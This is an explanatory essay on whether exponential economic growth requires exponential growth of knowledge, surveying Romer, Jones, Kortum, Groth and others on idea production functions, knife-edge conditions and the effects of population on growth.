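# Does exponential economic growth require exponential growth of knowledge?

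## The claim and the steps it depends on

Economic growth usually means a rise in output per person, which is a country's real gross domestic product (GDP, the value of a year's production at constant prices) divided by its population. *Chapter 13*, a set of textbook slides on growth (Boppart and Klenow, 2026), reports that output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.5% a year for 200 years, which amounts to a roughly twentyfold increase. Economists mostly agree that the main reason is that people have kept finding better ways of doing things. In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) took as his first premise that technological change, by which he meant better instructions for combining raw materials, "lies at the heart of economic growth".

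People often draw one of two conclusions from steady economic growth and the role of ideas in it. Some infer that knowledge must have grown exponentially, because output did. Others infer that output will keep growing exponentially as long as new ideas keep coming. Both conclusions need extra assumptions about how research, knowledge, productivity and output are connected.

### A constant percentage and a constant amount

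Growth is exponential when a quantity rises by the same percentage each period, so each increase is larger than the last. It is linear, or additive, when the quantity rises by the same amount each period. For example, if two economies start at 1, the one that grows by 2% a year is growing exponentially and the one that adds 0.02 a year is growing linearly.

| Years elapsed | Growing by 2% a year | Adding 0.02 a year | Linear economy's growth rate in the next year |
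|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.20 | 1.7% |
| 35 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 0.7% |
| 200 | 52 | 5.0 | 0.4% |

The two economies are almost the same size for the first decade, but after 200 years the exponential one is ten times as rich as the linear one. The linear economy adds 0.02 every year, so its percentage growth rate falls towards zero as the total grows.

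In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) worked out a simple case of how long an observer would have to wait to tell exponential growth from linear growth. If random disturbances have a standard deviation of 1% and the trend starts at 2% a year, the two forecasts take about ten years to differ by two standard deviations. This calculation treats the starting trend as known. Real observers have to estimate it from the same noisy figures, so they wait longer.

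The shape of a growth path also depends on the graph's scale. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, exponential growth is a straight line and linear growth is a curve that flattens. On an ordinary scale, linear growth is a straight line and exponential growth curves upwards.

Where output has grown exponentially, it has done so only for a limited time. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation*, a draft essay for the Roots of Progress website, quotes a calculation in which Romer projected 2% growth backwards from an income of $40,000 in the year 2000. He arrived at a hundredth of a cent in the year 1000, far too little to keep anyone alive, so the growth rate must have risen at some point in between. Growth is explosive when the percentage rate keeps rising. In the special case where the rate rises in proportion to output, output mathematically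 becomes infinite at a finite date.

### Productivity as what is left over

To connect ideas with output, economists start from a production function, an equation that gives the output a country can get from its inputs. The most common one is

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital (such as machines and buildings) and L is labour. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly output responds to capital; Boppart and Klenow set it at 0.34. Doubling both K and L doubles output, but doubling K alone raises it by only about 27%, because the same workers are spread over twice as many machines.

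The remaining term, A, multiplies everything else. It is total factor productivity, or TFP, and economists often use it as a stand-in for technology. Nobody observes it directly. Dividing the equation by L gives output per worker, and in terms of growth rates the result is

growth of Y/L = growth of A + α × growth of K/L

Statisticians can measure output per worker and capital per worker, and they can estimate α from capital's share of costs. The growth of A is then whatever makes the two sides balance, which is why economists call it a residual.

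Robert Solow made this calculation for the United States in 1957, using figures for 1909 to 1949. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* recounts that output per worker more than doubled in those forty years, while capital per worker rose by only about 30%. With α near a third, 30% more capital per worker accounts for a gain of about 9% in output per worker. Solow credited 87.5% of the rise in output per worker to technical change and 12.5% to capital. This surprised economists, who were used to thinking of growth as capital accumulation.

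Newer figures are similar. Boppart and Klenow estimate that US output per worker grew 2.37% a year between 1948 and 2020. They attribute 0.21 points of that to capital, 0.38 to human capital (chiefly longer schooling) and 1.79, about three quarters, to TFP. The TFP component varied widely: 3.19% a year until 1973, 0.72% from 1973 to 1995, 2.08% from 1995 to 2007 and 0.63% afterwards.

The residual, TFP, has no natural unit, so economists set it to 1 in some base year and track its ratio to that year. Its growth rate also depends on where its term, A, appears in the equation. Solow's A multiplies the whole right-hand side, while Boppart and Klenow's multiplies only labour, inside the bracket raised to the power 1−α. For the same economy, their 1.79% a year is equivalent to about 1.2% a year in Solow's form.

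Capital alone cannot sustain growth, since each extra machine per worker adds less output than the last, while every machine needs upkeep. But when Solow's A rises, more capital becomes worth having, so investment rises too. If capital keeps pace with output, output per worker ends up proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). With α at a third, a 1% rise in A eventually raises output per worker by about 1.5%.

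Callum Jones and colleagues use TFP in Solow's form to describe the United States since the Second World War. In their description, TFP starts at 1 in 1947 and rises by 0.025 every year. It grows by 2.5% in the first year, but after forty years it has doubled and its growth rate has halved to 1.25%. They find that this additive description fits the US record better than an exponential one. If they are right, TFP, the variable economists use to represent technology, does not grow by a constant percentage as is usually assumed.

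### Why ideas differ from machines

If A stands for ideas, it differs from the other inputs in the production function because ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use an idea at once without using it up. Machines and hours of work are rival, since one firm's use of them prevents another's. Charles Jones's *Growth and Ideas* (2004) traces this observation to an 1813 letter in which Thomas Jefferson compared passing on an idea to lighting one candle from another.

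Romer gives the example of a firm that makes hard disks. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, then builds a factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. Suppose the firm had instead spent 20,000 hours and designed a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory could make. With that design, two factories and 200 workers, it would produce three times the original amount of storage. Doubling every input, including engineering time, would therefore more than double its output.

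A country with ideas A and rival inputs X produces output F(A, X). Doubling the rival inputs alone gives F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X). Doubling the ideas as well gives F(2A, 2X) > 2F(A, X). Economists call the second property increasing returns to scale.

Many people can use the same idea at once, but a skill belongs to one person. Romer contrasts a design with the ability to add, which is tied to someone who can be in only one place at a time. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, and the skill disappears when its owner dies, whereas a formula remains available after its author's death. Because ideas can be shared in this way, a growing population has to divide up its land and machines but not its ideas. As Charles Jones stresses, output per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, but on the amount of capital per person.

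Nonrivalry explains why ideas can raise living standards for everyone at once, but not how quickly they do so. The hard-disk example compares levels of output with a worse and a better design, and it would hold even if better designs arrived once a decade or each improvement was smaller than the last. Predicting how output changes over time requires a separate assumption about how A changes. Romer assumed that each researcher's yearly output of designs rises in proportion to the number of designs that already exist. Under that assumption, a fixed number of researchers produces exponential growth, and Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth was therefore "more like an assumption than a result of the model".

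### Two inferences and four links

The backward inference is that because output per person has grown exponentially and ideas are the main cause, knowledge must also have grown exponentially, perhaps at the same rate. The forward inference is that output will keep growing exponentially because ideas drive growth and people will keep having them.

Either can fail while the other holds. If knowledge grows by a constant amount each year and every addition raises productivity by a constant percentage, output grows exponentially without exponential growth of knowledge, so the backward inference from output to knowledge is wrong. If new ideas arrive at a constant rate but each adds a constant amount to output, ideas drive all growth indefinitely, but that growth is linear.

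Both inferences run along the same chain, in opposite directions. It has four links:

1. Research effort yields new ideas.
2. New ideas add to the stock of knowledge.
3. The stock of knowledge raises productivity.
4. Productivity raises measured output.

How much research produces depends on how many people do it, on luck, and on what earlier researchers have already discovered. Pakes and Griliches modeled the link between research and inventions as a "knowledge production function", in which inventions depend on past research spending and a random disturbance. Existing knowledge might make the next discovery easier by supplying tools and methods, or harder because the easy discoveries have already been made. Growth models represent the net effect with a single exponent, φ.

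A new idea doesn't always enlarge the stock of ideas, because it can duplicate an old one or make it obsolete. If every new engine design drives an earlier one out of use, the number of designs in use stays the same even after decades of work. Romer acknowledged that the line between a new design and a copy is always somewhat ambiguous. He avoided the difficulty in his equations by assuming that new goods never displace existing ones, though he called this unrealistic.

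Knowledge and output per person can both grow exponentially but at different rates. In the simplest model that Charles Jones sets out, output per person is proportional to the stock of ideas raised to a power, σ (sigma), so its growth rate is σ times that of the stock. If σ is one half, knowledge has to grow by 4% a year for output per person to grow by 2%; if σ is 2, knowledge has to grow by only 1%. The relationship may not be a power function, however. If each new idea raises productivity by a fixed percentage, productivity grows exponentially even when the stock of ideas grows linearly.

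The last step is from productivity to measured output. Investment amplifies the effect of productivity, as described above. Output per person also depends on how many people work and for how many hours, so economists often prefer labour productivity, which is real GDP divided by hours worked. Measured output also depends on how well statisticians capture new and better goods in their price indexes.

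Different kinds of evidence test different parts of the chain from research to economic growth. Counts of papers, patents and discoveries are evidence about the flow of new ideas and, less directly, the stock. Comparisons of research staff with chip density or crop yields relate research effort to a technology's performance, but do not show how many ideas lay in between. TFP statistics and long-run GDP estimates measure productivity and output at the end of the chain. A slowdown in TFP could therefore mean that researchers are producing fewer ideas or that each idea adds less to production, and economists cannot distinguish the two from TFP data alone.

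### What counts as one unit of knowledge

There is a more basic difficulty with the statement that knowledge grows exponentially. It has no definite meaning until someone chooses a unit.

Suppose that productivity has grown by 2% a year for 200 years, from 1 to about 52. If an idea is whatever raises productivity by 1%, inventors produced about two ideas a year, or about 400 in all, and the stock of ideas grew linearly. If an idea is instead whatever adds 0.01 to productivity, they produced two in the first year and about 103 in the last, more than 5,000 in all, and the stock grew exponentially. Both accounts describe the same inventions and inventors. Someone could also define knowledge as the logarithm of productivity, in which case exponential productivity growth would mean linear knowledge growth by definition, and no evidence could show otherwise.

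Growth theorists use both kinds of unit. In Romer's model, A is a count of designs, so there is, in his words, "no conceptual problem measuring A". Each design adds a separate good, and with a fixed workforce output rises in proportion to the number of designs, so exponential growth in output requires exponential growth in the count. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) follows a different tradition, in which each idea raises productivity by a constant percentage on average, so a constant flow of ideas is enough for exponential growth. After a century of steady growth, someone using Romer's convention would say that the number of ideas had grown exponentially, and someone using the other would say that it had not, without their disagreeing about anything that happened.

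Bloom and colleagues call the question of units "troublesome" and their own answer "just a convenient definition", and they suggest that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. They offer some support for the definition, saying that patent statistics for most of the twentieth century are consistent with it.

Patents, however, are an unreliable measure of knowledge. Griliches (1998), in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*, a survey first published in 1990, remarks that economists have "almost no good measures" of the underlying rate of scientific and technical progress. A patent count gives the same weight to a minor improvement of little economic value as to an extremely valuable invention, and economists rarely know which is which. Sorting patents by type does not solve this problem, because the Patent Office classifies them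 by technical function. One subclass for dispensing liquids, for example, contained both a water pistol and a holy water dispenser. Patents can be counted, but there is no reason to expect each one to change productivity by the same percentage or the same absolute amount.

GDP grows by the same percentage whether economists measure it in dollars or in thousands of dollars. But knowledge has no such agreed scale, and switching from one reasonable scale to another can turn exponential growth into linear growth.

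Economists can avoid counting ideas by comparing the number of researchers directly with productivity growth. They can then test whether a fixed number of researchers can keep productivity growing by 2% a year. But they still have to choose a scale for measuring success. Suppose 100 researchers raise productivity by 0.02 every year while it climbs from 1 to 2. Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth per researcher, which halves in this example as annual growth falls from 2% to 1%. The amount each researcher adds per year stays the same. The economist Brad DeLong raised this objection in *Should-Read* (2017), within days of the paper's release. He agreed that research had become harder in the specification the paper used, but asked, "why should that be the benchmark?"

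## Growth models in which research builds on past knowledge

The benchmark that DeLong questioned, growth by a constant percentage, comes from growth theory. Economists usually build their models so that the economy can settle on a balanced growth path, along which every variable grows at a constant percentage rate. Each model needs an assumption that makes such a path possible, and economists have made these assumptions about technology, research and population.

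### Technology that grows by assumption

In Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, people save part of their output and invest it in machines. Output per worker stops rising once all saving goes on replacing worn-out machines, so accumulating capital cannot sustain growth on its own. This happens fairly quickly. In a related model with a simple calibration, Boppart and Klenow find that an economy closes half the gap to its long-run path in about five and a half years.

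To obtain lasting growth, economists add a technology that improves at a constant rate g:

dA/dt = g · A

Suppose technology, A, follows the equation dA/dt = gA, where dA/dt is the amount by which A rises per year and g is constant. The solution is A(t) = A(0) · e^(gt), which is exponential growth. If A multiplies labour in the production function, output per worker eventually grows at the rate g too.

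Boppart and Klenow's version has two such terms. One raises the productivity of labour by 1.4% a year, and the other makes investment goods 1.3% cheaper each year relative to consumption. They chose these rates to match US consumption per person, which grew by 2.07% a year. The model explains how capital keeps pace with technology, but its exponential growth comes entirely from the technology equations.

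### The idea production function

To explain why technology improves, economists replace the fixed rate g with an equation for research, known as the idea production function:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^φ

R is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant that measures their productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much the flow of new ideas rises when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If researchers often duplicate each other's work, λ is lower. At λ = 0.5, doubling their number raises the flow of ideas by only 41%.

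The exponent φ (phi) measures the net effect of existing knowledge on new discoveries. Past discoveries can help researchers make new ones, which Charles Jones calls "standing on shoulders", but they can also make new ideas harder to find by leaving fewer to discover. The exponent is positive if the first effect is stronger and negative if the second is. If the two cancel out, φ is zero and each researcher produces the same number of ideas a year however much people already know.

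A positive φ is not enough for exponential growth. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ · R^λ / A^(1−φ)

Suppose φ is 0.5 and the number of researchers is constant. Quadrupling the stock of knowledge then doubles the number of ideas they produce each year. But because the stock is four times as large, its growth rate halves.

With constant R and an initial growth rate g₀, the equation has three kinds of solution:

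- If φ = 1, then A(t) = A(0) · e^(g₀t), and growth is exponential.
- If φ < 1, then A(t) = A(0) · [1 + (1−φ)g₀t]^(1/(1−φ)), and the growth rate falls towards zero.
- If φ > 1, the growth rate keeps rising, and A becomes infinite after 1/((φ−1)g₀) years. With φ = 1.5 and initial growth of 2%, that takes 100 years.

These solutions describe knowledge. Output per person also depends on how strongly knowledge raises productivity, which Jones's simplest model represents with the exponent σ (sigma). The equation treats people as the only input to research. In some versions, research uses up part of output instead, so growth in output can increase research.

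### Exponential growth from constant research

Romer's 1990 model sets φ equal to 1. The growth rate of knowledge is then δ · R^λ, which does not depend on the stock of knowledge. Suppose 1,000 researchers increase the number of designs by 2% a year. When there are 100 designs, they add two a year, and when there are 10,000, they add 200. Each researcher is then a hundred times as productive, solely because there are more designs to build on.

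Economists call this fully endogenous growth, because it doesn't depend on anything growing outside the model. Groth (2016), in *Robustness issues and scale effects*, warns that the name suggests something deeper, when these models differ from others only in the value of a parameter.

In Romer's model, a permanent change in the amount of research permanently changes the growth rate. In Boppart and Klenow's version, growth is faster when people are more patient or research is more efficient, and slower when patents expire or the government taxes profits. An economy with a larger population also grows faster, because it has more researchers and a bigger market for each invention. If the population is too small or too impatient, nobody does research and growth stops.

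Grossman and Helpman in 1991, and Aghion and Howitt in 1992, reached the same result with quality-ladder models, in which researchers improve existing products. Each success makes the previous version obsolete, and the next researcher starts from the improved one. Jones explains that a researcher in these models produces a constant number of ideas, but each idea raises productivity by the same proportion, so it adds more than the one before.

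Suppose researchers have one new idea every five years, and each idea raises a product's quality by 10%. After a century, 20 ideas have raised quality from 1 to 6.7. The first idea added 0.1 and the twentieth added 0.6. The number of ideas grew linearly while quality grew exponentially, at about 1.9% a year. If every idea had added 0.1, quality would have risen only to 3.

In quality-ladder models, the size of an idea is the percentage it adds to productivity. Bloom and colleagues measure ideas the same way, whereas Romer counts designs. In both cases, a fixed research effort adds ever larger amounts to productivity.

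### Exponential growth inherited from population

If φ is 1, growth should accelerate when the number of researchers rises. Jones reports that the number of scientists and engineers doing research in France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States rose more than eightfold between 1950 and 1993. With λ = 1, the growth rate should also have risen eightfold, and even with λ = 0.5 it should have nearly tripled. Instead, US output per person stayed close to the trend of about 1.8% annual growth it had followed since 1870.

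In 1995 Jones therefore proposed a model with φ below 1. In this model the growth rate can stay constant only if R^λ and A^(1−φ) grow at the same rate. If the number of researchers grows at the rate n, that requires

long-run growth rate of A = λn / (1−φ)

The economy moves towards this rate by itself. If knowledge grows faster than this, A^(1−φ) outpaces R^λ and growth slows. If knowledge grows more slowly, growth speeds up. With λ = 1 and researchers increasing by 1% a year, knowledge eventually grows by 2% a year if φ is 0.5, by 1% if φ is 0 and by a third of a percent if φ is −2.

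Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. People still create technology inside the model, but lasting exponential growth depends on population growth from outside it. In the long run, the stock of knowledge is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power λ/(1−φ). Knowledge therefore grows exponentially if the number of researchers does, but only as a power of time if that number grows linearly. Population can grow exponentially because more people have more children. Kortum, whose model treats ideas as random draws, and Segerstrom later reached similar results.

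Research policy therefore changes the growth rate only temporarily, unlike in Romer's model. If a government permanently doubles the share of people who do research, growth speeds up at first, then returns to λn/(1−φ). With λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, knowledge ends up permanently four times as high as it would otherwise have been. With φ = −2, it ends up only 26% higher.

An economy can grow steadily for decades without having reached its long-run rate. In a later calculation, Jones attributed only about 20% of US growth since the Second World War to population growth in the countries that produce ideas, and the rest in roughly equal parts to longer schooling and a rising share of workers in research. Steady increases in schooling and the research share can keep growth constant for a long time, but neither can rise forever, so growth would eventually slow. Jones adds that the slowdown may be distant,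 because researchers are still a small share of the workforce and countries such as China and India are adding more of them.

### Research spread over more products

A third group of economists tried to keep Romer's result without the prediction that economies with larger populations grow faster. Young, Peretto, and Dinopoulos and Thompson published such models in 1998, and Howitt published one in 1999. In these models, researchers can either improve a product or add a new one. As the population grows, so does the number of products, and researchers spread out over them.

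Suppose a country has 1,000 researchers working on 100 products. Its population doubles, and it now has 2,000 researchers and 200 products, so each product still has ten researchers. If φ is 1 within each product line, ten researchers improve a product by the same percentage every year, and growth does not accelerate. But if the country moves a larger share of its workers into research, each product has more researchers, and growth is permanently faster.

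These models need φ to be exactly 1 within each product line, and they also need the number of products to grow in proportion to population. Jones writes the number of products as proportional to population raised to a power, which has to equal 1. If the power is lower, the number of researchers per product keeps rising and growth accelerates. If it is higher, researchers are spread so thinly that their share of the workforce no longer affects long-run growth. Although the titles of some of these papers refer to growth without scale effects, a larger population is still richer in their models because it has a greater variety of products.

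The evidence on these two conditions is mixed. In *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) cite Laincz and Peretto's finding that the number of US firms rises with population while the number of research workers per firm stays roughly stable. This supports the first condition. But they also accept Bloom and colleagues' finding that a given research effort produces smaller and smaller percentage gains within particular technologies, which contradicts the second.

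Aghion and colleagues therefore propose a model in which every product eventually stops improving. They distinguish research, which creates new products, from development, which improves existing ones. Film cameras are their main example. Manufacturers improved them from simple boxes to single-lens reflex cameras until few improvements were left. The digital camera then made new improvements possible in sensors, image processing and software.

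In the model, new firms invent products and existing firms improve them. At random moments a firm runs out of ideas, after which its product stays the same while others get better. When the product's quality has fallen to a fixed fraction of the average, the firm closes. New products enter at that fraction too, but their firms can still improve them. The fraction is set at 0.87 to fit US data, and the rate at which firms run out of ideas is set at 0.23 a year, so a firm can improve its product for a little over four years on average.

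The model is calibrated so that consumption per person grows 2% a year when population grows 1% a year. Improvements by existing firms contribute 1.78 percentage points of that growth and greater product variety contributes 0.33, while new products subtract 0.11 because they start below average quality. If population growth falls to zero, the effects of variety and new products both disappear, and growth continues at 1.78%.

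This result depends on the quality at which new products start. A fixed amount of research labour always creates a product with 87% of average quality, however high the average is. The effort needed to improve a product likewise depends on its quality relative to the average, so it does not rise when every product gets better. The authors rule out proportional gains from a fixed effort over the life of a single product, but such gains therefore return each time a new product replaces an old one. They acknowledge that if new products started at a fixed level of quality, average quality would eventually stop improving, and long-run growth would come only from variety and hence from population.

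They support their assumption with evidence that newer US manufacturing plants are more productive than older ones were when they started. This suggests that new firms inherit earlier knowledge, but it does not show that they will always inherit the same fraction of it for the same amount of research, as exponential growth requires.

### Growth that slows but never stops

If φ is below 1 and the number of researchers stays constant, exponential growth is impossible. Young wrote in 1998 that in this case "the development of the economy grinds to a halt". Groth, Koch and Steger showed in *When economic growth is less than exponential* (2010) that the economy can keep growing, but less than exponentially.

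They defined a family of growth paths in which the growth rate falls in proportion to its own size. They called the factor of proportionality the damping coefficient, β (beta). If growth is 2% a year and β is 0.5, the growth rate is itself falling by 1% a year, from 2% to 1.98% after one year. As growth slows, the slowdown becomes more gradual too. The resulting path is

x(t) = x₀ · (1 + αβt)^(1/β)

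where x₀ is the starting level and α is the initial growth rate, not the exponent on capital. As β approaches zero, the path becomes exponential. At β = 1 it is linear, and as β becomes very large it approaches complete stagnation.

The idea production function gives exactly these paths when R is constant. The growth rate of knowledge is then proportional to 1/A^(1−φ), so every 1% rise in knowledge lowers the growth rate by about (1−φ)%. With λ = 1, β therefore equals 1−φ. The table shows the paths when knowledge starts at 1 and initially grows by 2% a year.

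| φ | β | Level after 100 years | Level after 1,000 years | Growth rate in year 100 | Years until first doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.4 | 485 million | 2.0% | 35 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 121 | 1.0% | 41 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.0 | 21 | 0.67% | 50 |
| −2.1 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 0.28% | 122 |

The last row uses a value of φ close to the one implied by the research data of Bloom and colleagues. Even with this value, knowledge has no upper limit, though it takes 122 years to double and more than a thousand more to double again. Groth contrasts this unbounded growth with logistic growth, in which a quantity keeps rising but never passes a fixed ceiling.

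Output can grow faster than knowledge even when new ideas are the ultimate source of its growth. In the first model that Groth and colleagues examine, capital grows faster than output, which raises output further. For example, suppose the exponent on capital is one third, σ is two thirds and φ is −1. Knowledge then grows roughly with the square root of time, so each year adds less than the one before, but output grows linearly.

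But growth continues in that model only if people give future generations the same weight as themselves. If they value the future even slightly less, the best plan is eventually to stop research. The benefits of research arrive later, and with constant population and φ below 1, each researcher's contribution to growth keeps shrinking, so at some point everyone is more useful making goods. Groth and colleagues avoid this outcome in a second model, where people learn from ordinary production and don't have to give up output to obtain new ideas. Growth then slows but never ends, even if people value the future less than the present.

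The authors also fitted their formula to output per person in a sample of rich countries since the Second World War. The damping coefficients ranged from 0.17 for the United Kingdom, where initial growth was 2.3%, to 1.43 for Germany, where it was 12.4%. They described the fit as remarkable but did not claim that it was better than the explanation that these countries were moving towards exponential growth. Germany's rapid postwar growth would have slowed under either explanation.

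### Whether φ has to be exactly 1

If the number of researchers is constant, growth is exponential only when φ = 1 in the idea production function. Any higher value makes knowledge infinite at a finite date, and any lower value makes the growth rate fall towards zero. Economists call this a knife-edge condition. Solow complained in 1994 that one would have to "believe in the tooth fairy to expect that kind of luck". He was mainly criticising models in which capital alone sustains growth, but others have made the same objection to Romer's model.

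Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003), in *Endogenous Growth*, reply that the objection depends on writing the idea production function with fixed exponents. Economists chose that form for convenience, and it makes φ the same at every level of knowledge. They argue that lasting exponential growth requires only that the growth rate approach a positive number as the stock of knowledge becomes very large. Returns to knowledge can fall, rise or alternate along the way.

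A simple case is dA/dt = 0.01 + 0.01A, starting from A = 1. Knowledge grows by 2% a year at first, and the growth rate then falls, but only towards 1%. The first term could stand for what researchers discover unaided and the second for what existing knowledge contributes.

Dalgaard and Kreiner use a more general equation, in which growth depends on how easily knowledge can substitute for researchers. If substitution is easy (an elasticity above 1), growth settles at a positive rate that does not depend on population. If it is difficult (an elasticity below 1), the growth rate of knowledge falls to that of the population. The usual equation with fixed exponents assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, the boundary between these cases, so Jones's model relies on a special value too. Dalgaard and Kreiner see little hope of ever estimating the true elasticity.

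Their reply shows that φ does not have to equal 1 at every moment. But their example lets knowledge substitute for researchers so easily that, oddly, it keeps growing exponentially even when nobody does research. With no researchers, the first term in the simple case above disappears, leaving dA/dt = 0.01A. They also ask why a new piece of information would be completely useless for finding further ideas, however many others already exist. But when φ is between 0 and 1, every addition to knowledge helps later researchers, though by less and less.

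Growiec (2010), in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, defends exponential models differently, by proving that every rival also needs a knife-edge condition. If economists require a model to produce a smooth growth path whose form they have fixed in advance, they must impose at least one such condition, whether the path is linear, logistic or exponential. The proof takes a system of equations that the chosen path satisfies and adds a constant to one of them. The path then no longer satisfies the system, however small the constant is.

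That theorem concerns exact paths, so a model can fail its test while behaving almost as before. If a tiny constant is added to dA/dt = 0.02A, for instance, growth still approaches 2% a year. Growiec's more damaging result is that in any model with unlimited growth, even a tiny change to the equations can produce either a ceiling or an explosion, in which A becomes infinite at a finite date. Subtracting a tiny multiple of A² from 0.02A creates a ceiling, and adding it creates an explosion. The same is true of linear growth. If dA/dt = 0.02, subtracting a tiny multiple of A creates a ceiling, and adding a tiny multiple of A² creates an explosion.

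Fragility is therefore no reason to prefer one shape of growth to another. Jones had already conceded that every model of lasting exponential growth needs an equation in which something grows in proportion to itself, and that Solow's own model simply assumes one. He suggested asking where this assumption is most believable. Output does not rise in proportion to capital, because capital's share of income is only about a third. Ten hours of study a week probably does not increase people's skill in proportion to the skill they already have. But twice as many people, behaving in the same way, would have about twice as many children, so he considered the assumption least objectionable for population. Growiec quotes Solow as doubting this too, because birth rates probably depend on the size of the population, and social and environmental limits can produce logistic curves.

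How far φ is from 1 matters more in practice than whether it equals 1 exactly. With constant research and initial knowledge growth of 2% a year, the growth rate takes 1/(0.02 × (1−φ)) years to halve. That is 1,000 years if φ is 0.95, 50 years if φ is 0 and only 16 years if φ is −2.1. With φ = 0.95, knowledge would rise 6.7-fold in a century, compared with 7.4-fold under exponential growth. Romer's model would be a good approximation for that economy, although its central assumption, that φ = 1, would be false. Groth's impression is that such an approximation usually requires φ to be closer to 1 than the evidence warrants.

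### Constant and shrinking populations

If exponential growth of knowledge depends on exponential growth of population, it is unlikely to last. Charles Jones's *The End of Economic Growth* (2022) cites United Nations figures from 2019 that put the average number of children per woman at 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. A population needs slightly more than two to replace itself. Because ideas cross borders, the knowledge available to any one country depends on the combined population of all the countries that produce ideas.

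To isolate the effect of population, Jones assumes that everyone produces ideas while working, so research never stops for lack of incentive. If the population is constant, living standards then rise without limit, exponentially if φ is 1 and at a declining percentage rate if φ is lower. If the population shrinks by a constant percentage each year, they approach a ceiling, even if φ is 1.

The ceiling exists because a shrinking population can do only a finite amount of research. If the population falls by 1% a year forever, its total future research equals 100 years of research by today's population. With λ = 1, knowledge therefore approaches the level that a constant population would reach in 100 years.

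Jones calculates the ceiling on income per person for an economy growing by 1% a year when its population starts to fall by 1% a year. With φ = 1, the ceiling is about 2.7 times today's income. It is only 1.6–1.9 times today's income with the lower values of φ that he derives from the work of Bloom and colleagues. Those values are about −2 if λ is 1 and −1 if λ is 0.75. A slower population decline raises the ceiling because it leaves more time for research. If the population fell by 0.5% a year, the ceiling would be 7.4 times today's income with φ = 1, but only 1.9 times with φ = −2 and λ = 1.

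Jones also considers a version in which people choose how many children to have. In this version, a society that adopts the best policy early enough can return to growth in both population and living standards. If it waits too long, even the best policy leads to a shrinking population and stagnant living standards.

Aghion and colleagues are more optimistic, since growth in their model barely slows when population growth stops. But they consider only populations that grow or stay constant. Groth suggests that urbanisation and digital communication could partly replace population growth as a source of economic growth for a long time. Even with φ below 1, both could raise the output of a given number of researchers, but to sustain exponential growth they would have to keep raising it by a constant percentage every year.

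## Models that treat each idea as a random draw

In the equation with φ, a single exponent covers both how many ideas researchers find and how much each one is worth. A second group of growth models separates the two. In these models, researchers try ideas of varying quality, and producers use only the best one so far. Thomas Edison, for example, tested thousands of materials for his light bulb filament but needed only one that worked. Productivity growth then depends on how many ideas researchers try and how rare the very good ones are.

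### The best idea so far

Suppose every possible idea has a productivity, x, that nobody knows until someone tries it. Each trial is a random draw from all possible ideas. Let F̄(x) be the probability that a draw has a productivity of at least x. At high values of x, F̄ describes the upper tail of the distribution, which is thin if F̄ falls very quickly as x rises and thick if it falls more slowly.

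After K draws, the best idea has productivity Z_K, which is the record. Charles Jones (2023), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proved a theorem that links the record to the number of draws. Multiply K by the probability that a new draw beats the record. As K grows, the product settles down to a fixed distribution with a mean of 1. In symbols, for any m ≥ 0,

Pr[K · F̄(Z_K) ≥ m] → e^(−m) as K → ∞

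This follows because K · F̄(Z_K) is at least m only if none of the K draws is among the best fraction m/K of all possible ideas. Each draw misses that group with probability 1 − m/K, so K independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − m/K)^K, which approaches e^(−m) as K grows. With 1,000 draws and m = 1, the chance that none is in the best thousandth is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

The probability that the next idea beats the record therefore falls roughly as 1/K. Jones compares this to weather records. If the climate is stable, the chance that today is the hottest of the last K days is 1/K. The 1/K rule holds for any continuous distribution, but how far the record has risen after K draws depends on the distribution. The record Z_K is approximately the solution to F̄(Z_K) = 1/K.

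### Exponentially growing draws and a Pareto tail

Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) uses random draws to explain why US patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant for four decades while research employment grew sixfold. An earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), sets out the steps.

In his model, researchers can patent an idea only if it beats every earlier idea for the same product. The first idea always does, the second does with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/3, and so on. The expected number of patents after K ideas is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K, which is close to ln K + 0.58. A thousand ideas yield about 7.5 patents, and a million yield only about 14.4. To keep patenting at a steady rate, researchers have to raise the total number of ideas by a constant percentage each year, so research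 effort must eventually grow exponentially too.

A steady flow of patents produces exponential productivity growth if each patent raises productivity by the same percentage on average. Kortum proved that this average stays constant at every level of productivity only if the distribution is a Pareto distribution:

F̄(x) = x^(−β), for x ≥ 1

A higher β means a thinner tail. With β = 2, a quarter of the ideas better than 10 are also better than 20, and a quarter of the ideas better than 100 are also better than 200. A new record is therefore as likely to double productivity when productivity is high as when it is low.

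Setting Z_K^(−β) equal to 1/K gives a record of K^(1/β). If the number of draws grows at the rate g_K, productivity grows at the rate

g_Z = g_K / β

With β = 2, draws have to increase by 4% a year for productivity to grow by 2%. If each researcher makes a fixed number of draws a year, productivity follows the same path as in the idea production function with λ = 1 and φ = 1 − β. Kortum's model thus offers one reason why φ might be below 1. Earlier discoveries set a higher standard for the next idea to beat, though they do not otherwise interfere with later ones.

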